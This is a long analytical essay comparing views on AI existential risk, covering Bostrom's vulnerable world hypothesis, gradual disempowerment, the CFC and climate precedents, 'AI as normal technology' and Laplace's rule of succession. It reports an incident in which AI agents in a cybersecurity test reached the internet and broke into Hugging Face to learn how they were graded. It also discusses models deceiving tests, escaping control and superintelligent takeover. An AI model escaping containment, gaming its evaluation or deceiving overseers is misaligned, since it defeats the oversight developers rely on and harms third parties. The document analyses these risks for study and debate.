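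| From careless action, or as a direct effect (active vulnerability, direct exposure) | Farmers around the world grow the same few staple crops, so one engineered disease could ruin them | Farming and deforestation damage the ecosystems people live on |
| On purpose (intentional) | Intelligence services keep quiet about software flaws they hope to exploit | States keep nuclear weapons for deterrence |

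Liu and colleagues further divide passive and active vulnerabilities into built, institutional and cultural ones. The Spectre and Meltdown flaws in Intel's processors were a built vulnerability, because computers worldwide contained the same weak part. Bureaucratic incentives that block action on a known risk are an institutional vulnerability. Public distrust of government is a cultural vulnerability, because it can undermine the response to a disaster.

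The intentional class is a reminder that people often keep a weakness they know about. After Hurricane Katrina, the US government spent billions rebuilding New Orleans, although the city would remain unsafe even with better defences. A company makes a similar choice when it gives its AI agents wide access to customers' computers because customers find this convenient.

The typology is less successful at classifying AI. Liu and colleagues list misaligned AI as an intentional vulnerability and AI in general as an indirect exposure. But nobody intends misalignment, and a misaligned system that acts against people looks more like a hazard. Liu and colleagues also say that shared infrastructure such as the internet could count as an exposure rather than a vulnerability. These ambiguities make the typology more useful as a checklist of neglected weaknesses than as a strict classification.

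### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) starts from what technology makes possible. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. We can't put a ball back, and Bostrom thinks we have avoided a black one through luck rather than care.

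Bostrom's main example is a counterfactual called "easy nukes", in which building an atomic bomb takes only some glass, a piece of metal and a battery. Szilard discovers this in 1933 but cannot persuade other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why. If the government closes physics departments, the students it shuts out will wonder about the reason, and some will work it out. In Bostrom's optimistic version, the authorities might confiscate batteries and execute people for owning glass after a few cities have been destroyed. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can assemble a bomb, and the knowledge of how to make one endangers anyone who rebuilds.

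Nuclear bombs are hard to build because of the fissile material they need, not the energy. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost around $50,000. Before doing the physics, nobody could have known that the material would be the obstacle.

The hypothesis itself is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

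- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when national security is at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

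Bostrom defines civilisational devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population (now about 1.2 billion people) or a fall in global GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. He sets this bar below existential catastrophe because he wants to know what would justify drastic precautions, and a smaller disaster might be enough. He regards the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

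He describes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1 ("easy nukes"):** a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual will probably devastate civilisation with it.
- **Type 2a ("safe first strike"):** powerful actors have strong incentives to cause mass destruction. If missile submarines had been easy to track during the Cold War, the superpower that attacked first might have escaped retaliation.
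- **Type 2b ("worse global warming"):** a great many people each have a reason to do slight damage, and the total is devastating. This could have happened if the climate were several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide, so that we faced warming of 15 or 20 °C.
- **Type 0 ("surprising strangelets"):** a technology carries a hidden risk, and people who believe it is worth using destroy civilisation by accident. The name comes from an imagined physics experiment that turns the Earth into strange matter.

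A 1954 nuclear test shows how scientists can miss a risk. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb expected a yield of 6 megatons because they assumed that one form of lithium in it, lithium-7, would not contribute to the reaction. It did, and the yield was 15 megatons.

Frontier AI could fit any of the four types. It might help a lone attacker (Type 1), give states a reason to strike before a rival gains a decisive lead (Type 2a), give millions of firms an incentive to hand over decisions that people should keep (Type 2b), or turn out to be misaligned in a way its developers believed they had ruled out (Type 0). No single safety measure would deal with all of these.

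Nielsen calls the opposing position the Friendly World Hypothesis, the view that science is extremely unlikely to produce anything that makes the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. To show why past safety proves little, he imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and magnesium sand. Fire would be almost unknown, so nobody would worry about it. But magnesium can burn in carbon dioxide, and a chemist who learned to make a little oxygen and a strong spark might set the whole surface alight. The example shows that people can miss a danger through ignorance, but not that our own world contains one.

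### Why aligned AI might not be enough

Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025) applies the hypothesis to artificial superintelligence. He imagines a member of a doomsday cult asking an AI system for a virus as contagious as measles and as deadly as Ebola. A well-aligned system would refuse, but armies, open-source groups and people who object to restrictions would want systems that answer freely. Nielsen also cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent only a few hundred dollars making an open model much more helpful with pandemic agents.

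Such a cult is plausible. Aum Shinrikyo had more than 10,000 recruits by the mid-1990s, and some of its leaders tried to bring about the apocalypse they had predicted. In raids on the cult, police found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill over four million people, by one historian's estimate. The cult's attacks killed only dozens, largely because it was bad at using its weapons. Nielsen fears that AI would give a similar cult the skill Aum Shinrikyo lacked.

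He concludes that the basic danger is the power AI confers, whether people or machines wield it. He also argues that alignment research may be counterproductive, because it makes powerful AI easier to sell and so speeds up its development.

The first conclusion is persuasive if cheap and devastating technologies exist, but Nielsen admits that nobody knows of one. Defenders would have capable AI too, and could use it to design vaccines or find attackers, though he rightly says that nothing guarantees defence will keep up. His case against alignment research is weaker. A world full of misaligned systems would have all the dangers he describes, plus the danger from the systems themselves. Whether alignment work does more harm than good depends on how much it accelerates development, which nobody has measured.

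### Bostrom's remedy and its dangers

Bostrom doubts that governments could remove a Type 1 vulnerability by reducing the number of would-be destroyers. He thinks halving their number would more plausibly cut the risk by 5 or 10 per cent than by half. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, a billion or everyone, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anywhere from about a thousand down to one. Halving the number of attackers prevents disaster only if there were enough of them before and too few after. Halving is a change of about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so if our uncertainty is spread evenly over three to six orders of magnitude, this happens in 5 to 10 per cent of cases.

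He concludes that a general defence would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. To illustrate the policing, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI software analyses the recordings, human officers review anything suspicious, and police can intervene before an attack. He estimates that it would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He thinks waiting for a clear threat is risky, because such a system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery could spread online within hours. But he does not say that the benefits outweigh the drawbacks, and he lists many of the dangers. A despotic government could use the system to prevent rebellion, a majority could force its beliefs on everyone, and a bad ideology that took hold in a world government might never be removed.

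A surveillance state meant to prevent a catastrophe might cause a more lasting one if nobody could overthrow it. Ord classes an inescapable dystopia as an existential catastrophe, whereas civilization might recover from the devastation Bostrom hopes to prevent.

False alarms would be another problem. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If the system wrongly flagged 1 innocent person in 1,000, it would produce about 8 million false alarms, or about 1,000 for each real plotter.

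Surveillance would also do little about Type 2a vulnerabilities, because the states running it would be the ones with the incentive to attack. Bostrom accepts that it might make these vulnerabilities worse. Liu and colleagues argue that it could, because AI surveillance capable of catching someone engineering a pandemic might also reveal hidden nuclear forces, which would weaken deterrence. Nobody has a credible plan for getting every country to join, and a single gap in coverage could be enough to allow a biological attack.

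Bostrom also suggests narrower measures, such as having a few closely monitored companies make all synthetic DNA. These resemble the American screening rules and carry much less danger of tyranny, but protect only against threats that somebody has already thought of.

### Decisive and accumulative AI risk

Most of Bostrom's examples involve a dramatic discovery or a sudden attack. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes such decisive risks from accumulative ones. On the decisive hypothesis, an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a takeover by a superintelligence, causes extinction or permanent decline. On the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions weaken society over time until some trigger causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

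The main scenario in Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) combines manipulation by AI assistants, digital and biological insecurity, surveillance and loss of trust, economic disruption, and violations of rights. If AI-generated falsehoods had persuaded people to ignore health officials, automation had cut tax revenue, and repeated cyberattacks had exhausted the hospitals, an outbreak that the country could once have contained might bring down several systems together.

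Small failures do spread this way. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, which grounded flights and forced hospitals to postpone operations. But engineers repaired most of the damage within days. For the accumulative hypothesis to hold, something would have to prevent that kind of repair on a global scale. Kasirzadeh leaves the critical threshold for another study, so it is hard to say what evidence would show whether society was approaching it.

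Her distinction still has a practical attraction. In 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that the concerns of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious". But if everyday harms can accumulate into a catastrophe, people focused on existential risk and people focused on AI ethics share an interest in preventing them.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes a path to existential catastrophe without a final shock. It argues that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they depend on people. Employers need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to human needs.

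A company may automate its work because its competitors have, and a government may use AI administrators because they are quicker. Each step could look sensible, but together they could gradually deprive people of wages, influence over what their culture produces, and the means to put pressure on the state, even if no AI system is hostile. The losses reinforce one another, since people with little economic power find it harder to win laws that would protect them.

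In Chin's economic path, people without viable jobs eventually cannot afford basic necessities. Testing individual models would not detect this problem, so much of the protection would have to come from how society uses AI and provides for people.

Countries that depend on oil revenue offer a partial test of whether citizens lose political influence when their government needs them less economically. A government with oil revenue needs less tax from its citizens, so it may have less reason to listen to them. In 2001 Michael Ross found that oil wealth was associated with less democracy. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined individual countries over long periods and reported in 2011 that oil did not generally cause authoritarian rule. Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. The evidence suggests that citizens' loss of economic leverage can matter, but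 that strong institutions may survive it.

Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include feedback that worsens the danger but leave out feedback that would check it. People who are losing their jobs or influence may strike, vote for restrictions or form movements. This is a good reason to doubt forecasts of smooth decline. But strikes work because employers need workers, so resistance would be most effective before AI had replaced them. Jedlička also expects that the mere anticipation of transformative AI could cause major social conflict, a break he calls a "social singularity". Resistance might therefore be dangerous even if it prevented disempowerment.

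### Chlorofluorocarbons and the ozone layer

The best historical case for worrying about ordinary products is the damage that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) did to the ozone layer. Thomas Midgley and his colleagues developed CFCs in 1928 to replace refrigerants that were toxic or flammable. CFCs were neither, and manufacturers later used them in spray cans and foam as well.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to CFCs after their release. The gases drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields living things from ultraviolet light. The reactions do not use up the chlorine, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

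The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses continued. In 1985, three British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen by more than a third. Models had not predicted this loss because they left out reactions on the surfaces of polar clouds. Governments agreed to the Montreal Protocol in 1987 and later strengthened it to phase out CFCs, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

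The danger extended far beyond the ozone hole over Antarctica. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues simulated a world in which CFC production kept growing by 3 per cent a year. By 2065 the simulated world had lost about two-thirds of its ozone. The chemist Paul Crutzen pointed out in his Nobel lecture that if industry had chosen bromine compounds instead, which destroy ozone much more efficiently, a catastrophic hole could have opened over the whole world in the 1970s, before scientists knew enough to explain it.

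CFCs therefore support one important warning about AI, that a product can pass every safety test people think to give it and still threaten the world through an effect they haven't considered. Nobody used CFCs as a weapon, and 46 years passed between their development and Molina and Rowland's warning.

However, scientists had been measuring the ozone layer since the 1920s, so they could see the loss in their records. Nobody has a comparable way to measure human influence over institutions. A few companies made most CFCs, and they could develop affordable substitutes. A few companies also build frontier AI, but no substitute offers its benefits without its general capability.

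The Montreal Protocol also counts against the more pessimistic reading of Bostrom, because it dealt with a global danger without a world government or mass surveillance. Nielsen acknowledges that people have often solved technological problems as they arose, but doubts that institutions could adapt quickly enough to superintelligence. Governments took 13 years to get from the first CFC warning to a treaty, and they had that much time because the damage built up slowly.

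### Climate change

Climate change is a less encouraging precedent. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the Earth by 5 or 6 °C. Knut Ångström disagreed, arguing that carbon dioxide already absorbed nearly all the heat it could. Nielsen compares their dispute with the present one over AI, because both sides relied on simple models that could not settle it. Satisfactory models began to appear in the 1950s and 1960s, and scientists reached a consensus in the 1980s and 1990s.

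That consensus did not solve the problem. Governments signed a climate convention in 1992, but annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have since risen by more than half. Unlike CFCs, fossil fuels were essential to almost every industry, so cutting them meant changing the whole economy. AI is becoming hard to give up for the same reason. If people wait for agreement about the danger before limiting how much they depend on AI, agreement may no longer be enough.

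Physics makes climate change easier to predict, and warming is roughly proportional to emissions, so every cut helps. The harm from giving up control to AI might not be proportional to how much control is given up. A society could hand over many decisions without obvious harm and then discover that it could not take them back.

The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026* (2026) lists climate change and military AI among five of the biggest risks facing humanity. Climate change can plainly cause a global catastrophe, but people who argue that it could cause an existential one usually add wars, famines and failing states. Like Kasirzadeh, they then have the difficulty of showing that the combined damage would be permanent.

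### AI as a multiplier of other dangers

Daniel Zimmer and Johanna Rodehau-Noack take this view in their nuclear winter comparison, which they wrote for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) and CISAC published. They see a cascade of disruption already beginning, as disinformation spreads distrust, social media algorithms increase polarisation and synthetic media weaken democratic debate.

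The comparison usefully draws attention to indirect harm, but nuclear winter begins with nuclear war, which is a sudden and violent hazard. Scientists can also model each link between soot, sunlight and harvests, albeit with uncertain results, but nobody can yet model the links between disinformation, distrust and the collapse of a state.

Angela Kellett, who began her career in nuclear non-proliferation, made a related argument in the Federation of American Scientists' *AI Didn't Invent Existential Risk* (August 2026). After an 18-month project on nuclear, biological, cyber and military risks, she came to see AI as changing the speed, scale and interaction of existing dangers.

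The project's main report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026), treats risk as threat × vulnerability × consequence, and points out that AI may increase all three. AI could give attackers new abilities, make institutions depend on systems they don't understand, and leave less time to respond. Because the factors multiply, if AI raised each by half, the risk would more than triple (1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4).

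This approach works well for misuse, where AI strengthens a known hazard, but less well for loss of control. The report notes that, with highly autonomous systems, weak oversight could itself produce the threat. The factors would then no longer be separate, and improving hospitals or food reserves would not restrain the system.

### How far "existential" can stretch

Critics can fairly ask whether this view makes every serious social problem existential. Liu and colleagues count greeting rituals that involve close contact as active cultural vulnerabilities, because they help diseases spread. A handshake may contribute slightly to a pandemic, but if that is enough, slow courts and bad schools would qualify too, and the term would not help a government decide what to fix first.

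Lopez-Claros and Miller (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, report that the world has about 60 active conflicts and has breached seven of nine planetary boundaries, which are proposed safe limits for the Earth's natural systems. These signs of strain are alarming, but they don't show how close civilisation is to a collapse, let alone a permanent one.

Liu and colleagues make a better argument when they point out that civilisations have merged. When Rome fell in the west, China was unaffected, whereas a collapse today could reach everyone and leave no unaffected society to help. That makes a global collapse more likely than it once was, but a loss isn't permanent just because it is large. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed at least a third of its people within a few years.

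Of the arguments in this group, gradual disempowerment best fits the word "existential", because it explains why people might not recover. They would have lost the economic and political power they needed to change course. The devastation Bostrom describes need not be permanent, and Kasirzadeh's hypothesis assumes that a collapse would be unrecoverable more than it explains why.

A social weakness that is not existential in itself can still be extremely important, because it could remove one of the last chances to stop something that would end humanity. For example, people who no longer believed official warnings might refuse to support shutting down a misaligned AI system until it was too late.

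## The view that AI is an ordinary technology and past fears count against alarm

Some people who worry about AI's effects on work, trust and democracy don't believe that it will end humanity. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have developed this view most fully. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed societies over decades while people stayed in charge. Like Kasirzadeh, they worry about harms that build up slowly, but they think such harms are unlikely to be existential.

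Other sceptics make the simpler argument that people have often predicted that an invention would destroy the world, and none has. Narayanan and Kapoor's case is stronger because it doesn't rely on that record.

### Slow diffusion

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that they call AI "normal" because they see it as a tool people can keep under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs, and expect it to spread through the economy much as earlier general-purpose technologies did. They don't mean that AI is mundane or predictable.

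A new language model may appear suddenly, but companies need time to build products with it, and people need even longer to change how they work. Electricity is the main precedent. Electric power had little measurable effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. The gains came after factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and supervised workers.

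Safety concerns slow adoption further. The medical software company Epic sold a tool for predicting sepsis that had looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it was partly detecting the doctor's own diagnosis. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because engineers could not let them learn from millions of crashes the way a chess program learns from millions of lost games.

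Although 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, but the history of electricity is still a good reason to doubt that AI will transform the whole economy at once.

Slow adoption is a much weaker reason to doubt that AI could cause a sudden disaster. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. Their answer to misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers. An AI system that escaped its developer's control would not have to wait for adoption either.

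### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment. They reject the single scale of intelligence on which people who fear superintelligence often place animals, humans and future AI. People today are biologically similar to their distant ancestors, but better tools and knowledge have made them far more powerful. If AI is one more tool, it should be compared with people who are using AI, not with people working unaided.

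Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep becoming more capable. But to cause a catastrophe, a capable system also needs power, such as money, access to networks or authority over decisions. People who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone could deny such a system power, so they concentrate on giving it good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on limiting its power. Security engineers already restrict programs to the access they need and install automatic cut-offs that stop a system when it crosses a safety limit.

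On accidents, "AI as Normal Technology" compares AI to nuclear power rather than nuclear weapons. The harm from a reactor accident falls mainly on the country that allowed the reactor, so governments had little reason to race towards unsafe ones. The comparison fits an AI system that runs a hospital or a railway, but not one that spreads across borders. The paper also excludes military AI from its argument.

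"AI as Normal Technology" calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that further research could show whether it is. The asteroid YR4 posed such a risk in early 2025, when astronomers gave it about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more observations settled the matter. More observations are unlikely to settle the chance of nuclear war in the same way. A speculative risk can still deserve attention, as YR4 did while astronomers were uncertain.

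Narayanan and Kapoor explain their doubts about the risk with the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it stole them, its owners would shut it down long before anyone gave it an important job. A robot that behaved well until it had enough power to do otherwise would be more worrying. They regard this kind of deception as an engineering problem, and point out that developers can inspect a model's internals and use other AI systems to help catch it. Much of the disagreement about AI is over whether they are right, because a model that recognises tests could pass them and still be dangerous.

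They also predict that AI won't greatly outperform trained people at forecasting political events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The prediction about persuasion is especially important to their case, because a system far more persuasive than any person could get power from the people who were supposed to withhold it.

### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face to find out how OpenAI was grading them. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to dangers that arise while a developer is still building and testing a model, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as cybersecurity.

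These are serious concessions. The 2025 essay argued that most of the risk comes from deployment, where slow adoption gives people time to respond. But a model that can attack another company during a test can do harm before anyone adopts it.

Kapoor and Narayanan still think the best remedy is to control what agents can do. They say known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, and that extra money would probably achieve more in control research than in alignment research. They do not regard a rogue agent as catastrophic in itself. They would identify the specific harms it could do and build defences against each, starting with cyberattacks, which agents can carry out on their own.

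They also think the incidents support their "continuity hypothesis", because the agents' misbehaviour became public while the agents were still bad at hiding it and far from causing serious harm. The public reaction was fierce, even though the damage was small. The incidents fit the hypothesis, but we would also expect to see them early on if agents later became good at hiding, so we can't infer from them whether later systems will be as easy to catch.

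### Resilience and non-proliferation

Non-proliferation policies limit who can have powerful AI, for example through licences or bans on publishing model weights. Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to withstand and adapt to harm.

The best precedents for this view come from the internet. Worms, programs that spread by themselves between computers, caused billions of dollars of damage, and for a while teenagers could bring down major websites. Companies responded by paying people to report flaws, building safer browsers and operating systems, and fixing faults more quickly, and governments did not restrict computers. Automated tools that find flaws on a scale no person could match have been freely available for years, and defenders have made good use of them.

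The American government tried to restrict encryption software by imposing export controls, proposing to give itself secret access to private messages, and opening a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Courts and officials eventually reversed these restrictions, and encryption became essential to online banking and shopping. Kapoor and Narayanan fear that officials who tried to keep advanced AI scarce would make a similar mistake on a larger scale. They estimate that models anyone can use are only months behind the frontier. The controls would have to keep getting stricter to preserve even that short delay. The controls would also leave more of the economy dependent on a few models, so a flaw in one could affect everyone.

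These are good arguments against relying on non-proliferation alone. But Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the few months it provides may be valuable if defenders use them to repair their systems. They also admit that American governments have invested little in resilience, partly because resilience needs cooperation between many agencies.

The choice is harder if uncontrollable superintelligence is possible. *AI as Normal Technology* acknowledges that publishing powerful models could make such a system harder to control, while restricting them could concentrate power in a few companies. It recommends going ahead cautiously with open models and being ready to change course. However, changing course would not protect people from models already published. Resilience is also most useful when survivors can repair the damage. Only resilience measures that stop the harm from becoming total would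 help against extinction.

### Fears that did not come true

Warnings about AI became more prominent in the autumn of 2026. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the technology journalist Franzen (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10 per cent. Franzen believes that any AI powerful enough to destroy humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it. He doesn't explain how intelligence would lead to kindness, and people have often used great intelligence for cruel purposes.

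The psychologist Steven Pinker has been sceptical of alarm about AI since at least 2018. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, criticises "AI 2027", a scenario in which a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. Newport (2026), in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, objects that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, and that futurists have been talking about self-improving machines since the 1960s. The age of the idea is weak evidence against it, since people also talked about flying machines for centuries before anyone built one. AI companies have also now automated much of their own programming, which was not possible in the 1960s.

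Failed predictions of disaster make such scepticism attractive. Three of them are especially well known:

| Fear | What people expected | What happened | Baseless or prevented? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replicating nanomachines | In 1986 the engineer Eric Drexler warned that tiny machines able to copy themselves might consume the living world ("grey goo") | Nobody has built one, and in 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix argued that manufacturers would not need them | Neither, because the danger never existed to be tested |
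| The year 2000 computer bug | Programs that stored years as two digits would mistake 2000 for 1900, and banks and power grids might fail | There were few serious failures, after repairs that cost perhaps $300 billion or more | Largely prevented, though some of the spending was probably unnecessary |
| Mass famine | In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s | Famines killed a few million, and food production outpaced population | Greatly exaggerated, but higher harvests took years of costly work |

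The year 2000 computer bug shows how hard it is to tell why a feared disaster didn't happen. Programmers found and repaired many real faults. One fault that remained in a Sheffield hospital computer caused it to miscalculate the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. But countries that spent far less on repairs, such as Italy, also had few serious problems.

Ehrlich's famine forecast is better evidence for the sceptics. He underestimated people's ability to solve the problem, and plant breeders had begun work on the solution long before he wrote. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970. But it rose because governments and farmers invested in new seeds, fertiliser and irrigation, so the failed forecast does not justify doing nothing.

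Of these fears, only the one about nanomachines was of human extinction. Ehrlich expected mass starvation, and hardly anyone thought the computer bug would kill everybody. A list of extinction fears might also include the ignition of the atmosphere, particle colliders and a few others, but it would be much shorter than a list of failed predictions of disaster. It would also leave out dangers that nobody feared in time, such as the damage CFCs did to the ozone layer.

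### The rule of succession

Sceptics could turn this record into a number with the rule of succession, which the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace derived in the eighteenth century. If *n* feared technologies have come and gone without causing extinction, the rule gives the next one a chance of 1/(*n* + 2). The derivation is short:

1. Let *p* be the unknown chance that a feared technology causes extinction, and assume it is the same for all of them. Before looking at the record, treat every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely.
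2. The chance of *n* safe technologies in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After seeing such a run, give each value of *p* a weight in proportion to this.
3. The weighted average of *p* is ∫*p*(1 − *p*)ⁿd*p* ÷ ∫(1 − *p*)ⁿd*p*, with both integrals running from 0 to 1. This equals 1/[(*n* + 1)(*n* + 2)] ÷ 1/(*n* + 1), or 1/(*n* + 2).

After 20 safe technologies, the next would still have a 1 in 22 chance of causing extinction, or about 4.5 per cent, which is hardly reassuring. On the same assumptions, the chance that at least one of the next 20 would cause extinction is 20/41, or nearly half.

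These high figures come partly from the starting assumption. With no record at all, the rule gives a chance of one half, and few people would have given that estimate for the first invention anyone feared. Suppose someone instead started with an estimate of 1 in 100, held as firmly as if she had reached it by applying Laplace's rule to 98 safe technologies. After seeing 20 safe technologies, her estimate would be 1 in 120.

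The answer also depends on the reference class, the set of cases we count as similar. If we include every invention that anyone ever called world-ending, *n* might be 200, and the chance would be about 0.5 per cent. If we include only those that serious scientists thought could cause extinction, *n* might be 5, and the chance would be 1 in 7. If we include only machines that can outthink people and act on their own, *n* is 0, and the chance is again one half. The rule doesn't specify which class to use. To choose one, we need to know what makes a technology dangerous and whether AI has those features.

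Some of the past fears are also unresolved. Nuclear weapons have not caused extinction in about eighty years, but they still could, so it is too early to count them as safe.

Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that AI risk has no useful reference class. Insurers can price the risk of a car accident because they have records of many similar accidents, but forecasters of AI catastrophe have no comparable records. This objection applies to reassuring estimates as much as alarming ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also use the history of electricity to predict that AI will be adopted slowly. That comparison is easier to defend, because economists have watched several general-purpose technologies spread from beginning to end.

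Makrehchi argues that history contains no complete break, only rapid changes that institutions eventually absorbed. Examples include the printing press and the Columbian Exchange, the movement of people, crops and diseases across the Atlantic after 1492. The world as a whole absorbed the Columbian Exchange, but those diseases, together with war and forced labour, may have killed most of the people in the Americas. Makrehchi does not treat the historical record as proof of safety, and proposes tests of whether AI is still following the usual pattern. Two warning signs would be AI systems that improve their own training without human oversight, and harm that grows faster than oversight can reduce it. These tests are more useful than a count of past inventions because they rely on evidence about AI itself.

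### What survivors cannot observe

Nobody could look back on human extinction, however dangerous technology is. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called this blind spot the "anthropic shadow" in a 2010 paper. They argued that if we estimate the risk of a catastrophe from how often it has happened in our past, we will underestimate the risk of those that would have left no observers.

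If 1,000 inhabited planets each invented 20 feared technologies, and each technology had a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction, about 122 planets would survive all 20. If the chance were 0.1 per cent, about 980 would. In both cases, historians on every surviving planet would find that none of the 20 technologies had caused extinction there.

Philosophers disagree about whether our own clean record is evidence of safety. John Leslie imagined a prisoner who survives a firing squad because every marksman misses. The prisoner could not have observed anything else, yet he has good reason to suspect that they missed on purpose. If we treat our survival in the same way, it favours the safer figure by about eight to one (980 to 122). Teruji Thomas argued in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024) that the shadow does not bias estimates made from the historical record. If he is right, the sceptics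 can use the record, but they still have to justify their reference class.

Disasters that leave many witnesses avoid most of this problem. We can learn how often particular safeguards fail from reactor meltdowns, laboratory infections and terrorist attacks. For asteroids, scientists can also study craters on the Moon, which record impacts whether or not anyone on Earth would have survived them, but there is no such outside record for technology. Smaller disasters are most informative about larger ones when the same process could cause both. The Hugging Face break-in is therefore better evidence about loss of control than even many wrong answers from chatbots.

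### Which popular arguments survive

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstructed three common objections as formal arguments and concluded that none gives a compelling reason to set the risk aside. Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on these risks, but readers can check the reasoning themselves.

The distraction argument is that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias and misinformation. Swoboda and colleagues found little evidence of this. In 2024, for example, California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill aimed at catastrophic risks. The researchers accept that some trade-offs are possible, since removing bias from training data might do nothing to prevent an existential catastrophe. But even if talk of extinction did distract from present harms,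 that would not show that the risk of extinction is small.

According to the argument from human frailty, the danger comes from people's recklessness, greed and poor judgement, so dealing with those failings would leave little need to study superintelligence. Swoboda and colleagues agree that many serious risks would shrink if people behaved better. But if every technological disaster is blamed on human frailty, the claim becomes trivial. Someone also has to study the extreme scenarios to find out which failings could lead to them.

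According to the checkpoints argument, people would have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. Pinker's advice about a doomsday computer was "don't build one", and in 2016 Eric Schmidt suggested that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues think checkpoints are unpromising once a superintelligence exists, because it could copy itself, break into other systems and manipulate people. Their conclusion follows if a superintelligence outperforms people at nearly everything, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that AI would outperform people who have their own AI.

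Swoboda and colleagues consider Pinker's earlier checkpoint more promising. For it to work, developers would have to recognise a dangerous system before building it, and competitors would have to agree not to build it either. No frontier company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. Agreement looks less remote now that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have supported a slowdown, but recognising a dangerous model before training it is still difficult.

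## The view that no earlier technology is a close enough guide

Laplace's rule has no past cases to draw on if we count only machines that can outthink people and act on their own. Some researchers think this is the right way to count. They argue that comparing advanced AI with a bomb, a reactor or a virus understates the danger, because none of these can plan, change its behaviour to fool its overseers, or design a better version of itself.

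Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) make this case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The "it" is superintelligence. They think that anyone who builds it with methods like today's will lose control of it, and that it will have a reason to kill us and the ability to do so. They don't think the systems of 2025 could kill everyone, and they don't predict when superintelligence will arrive.

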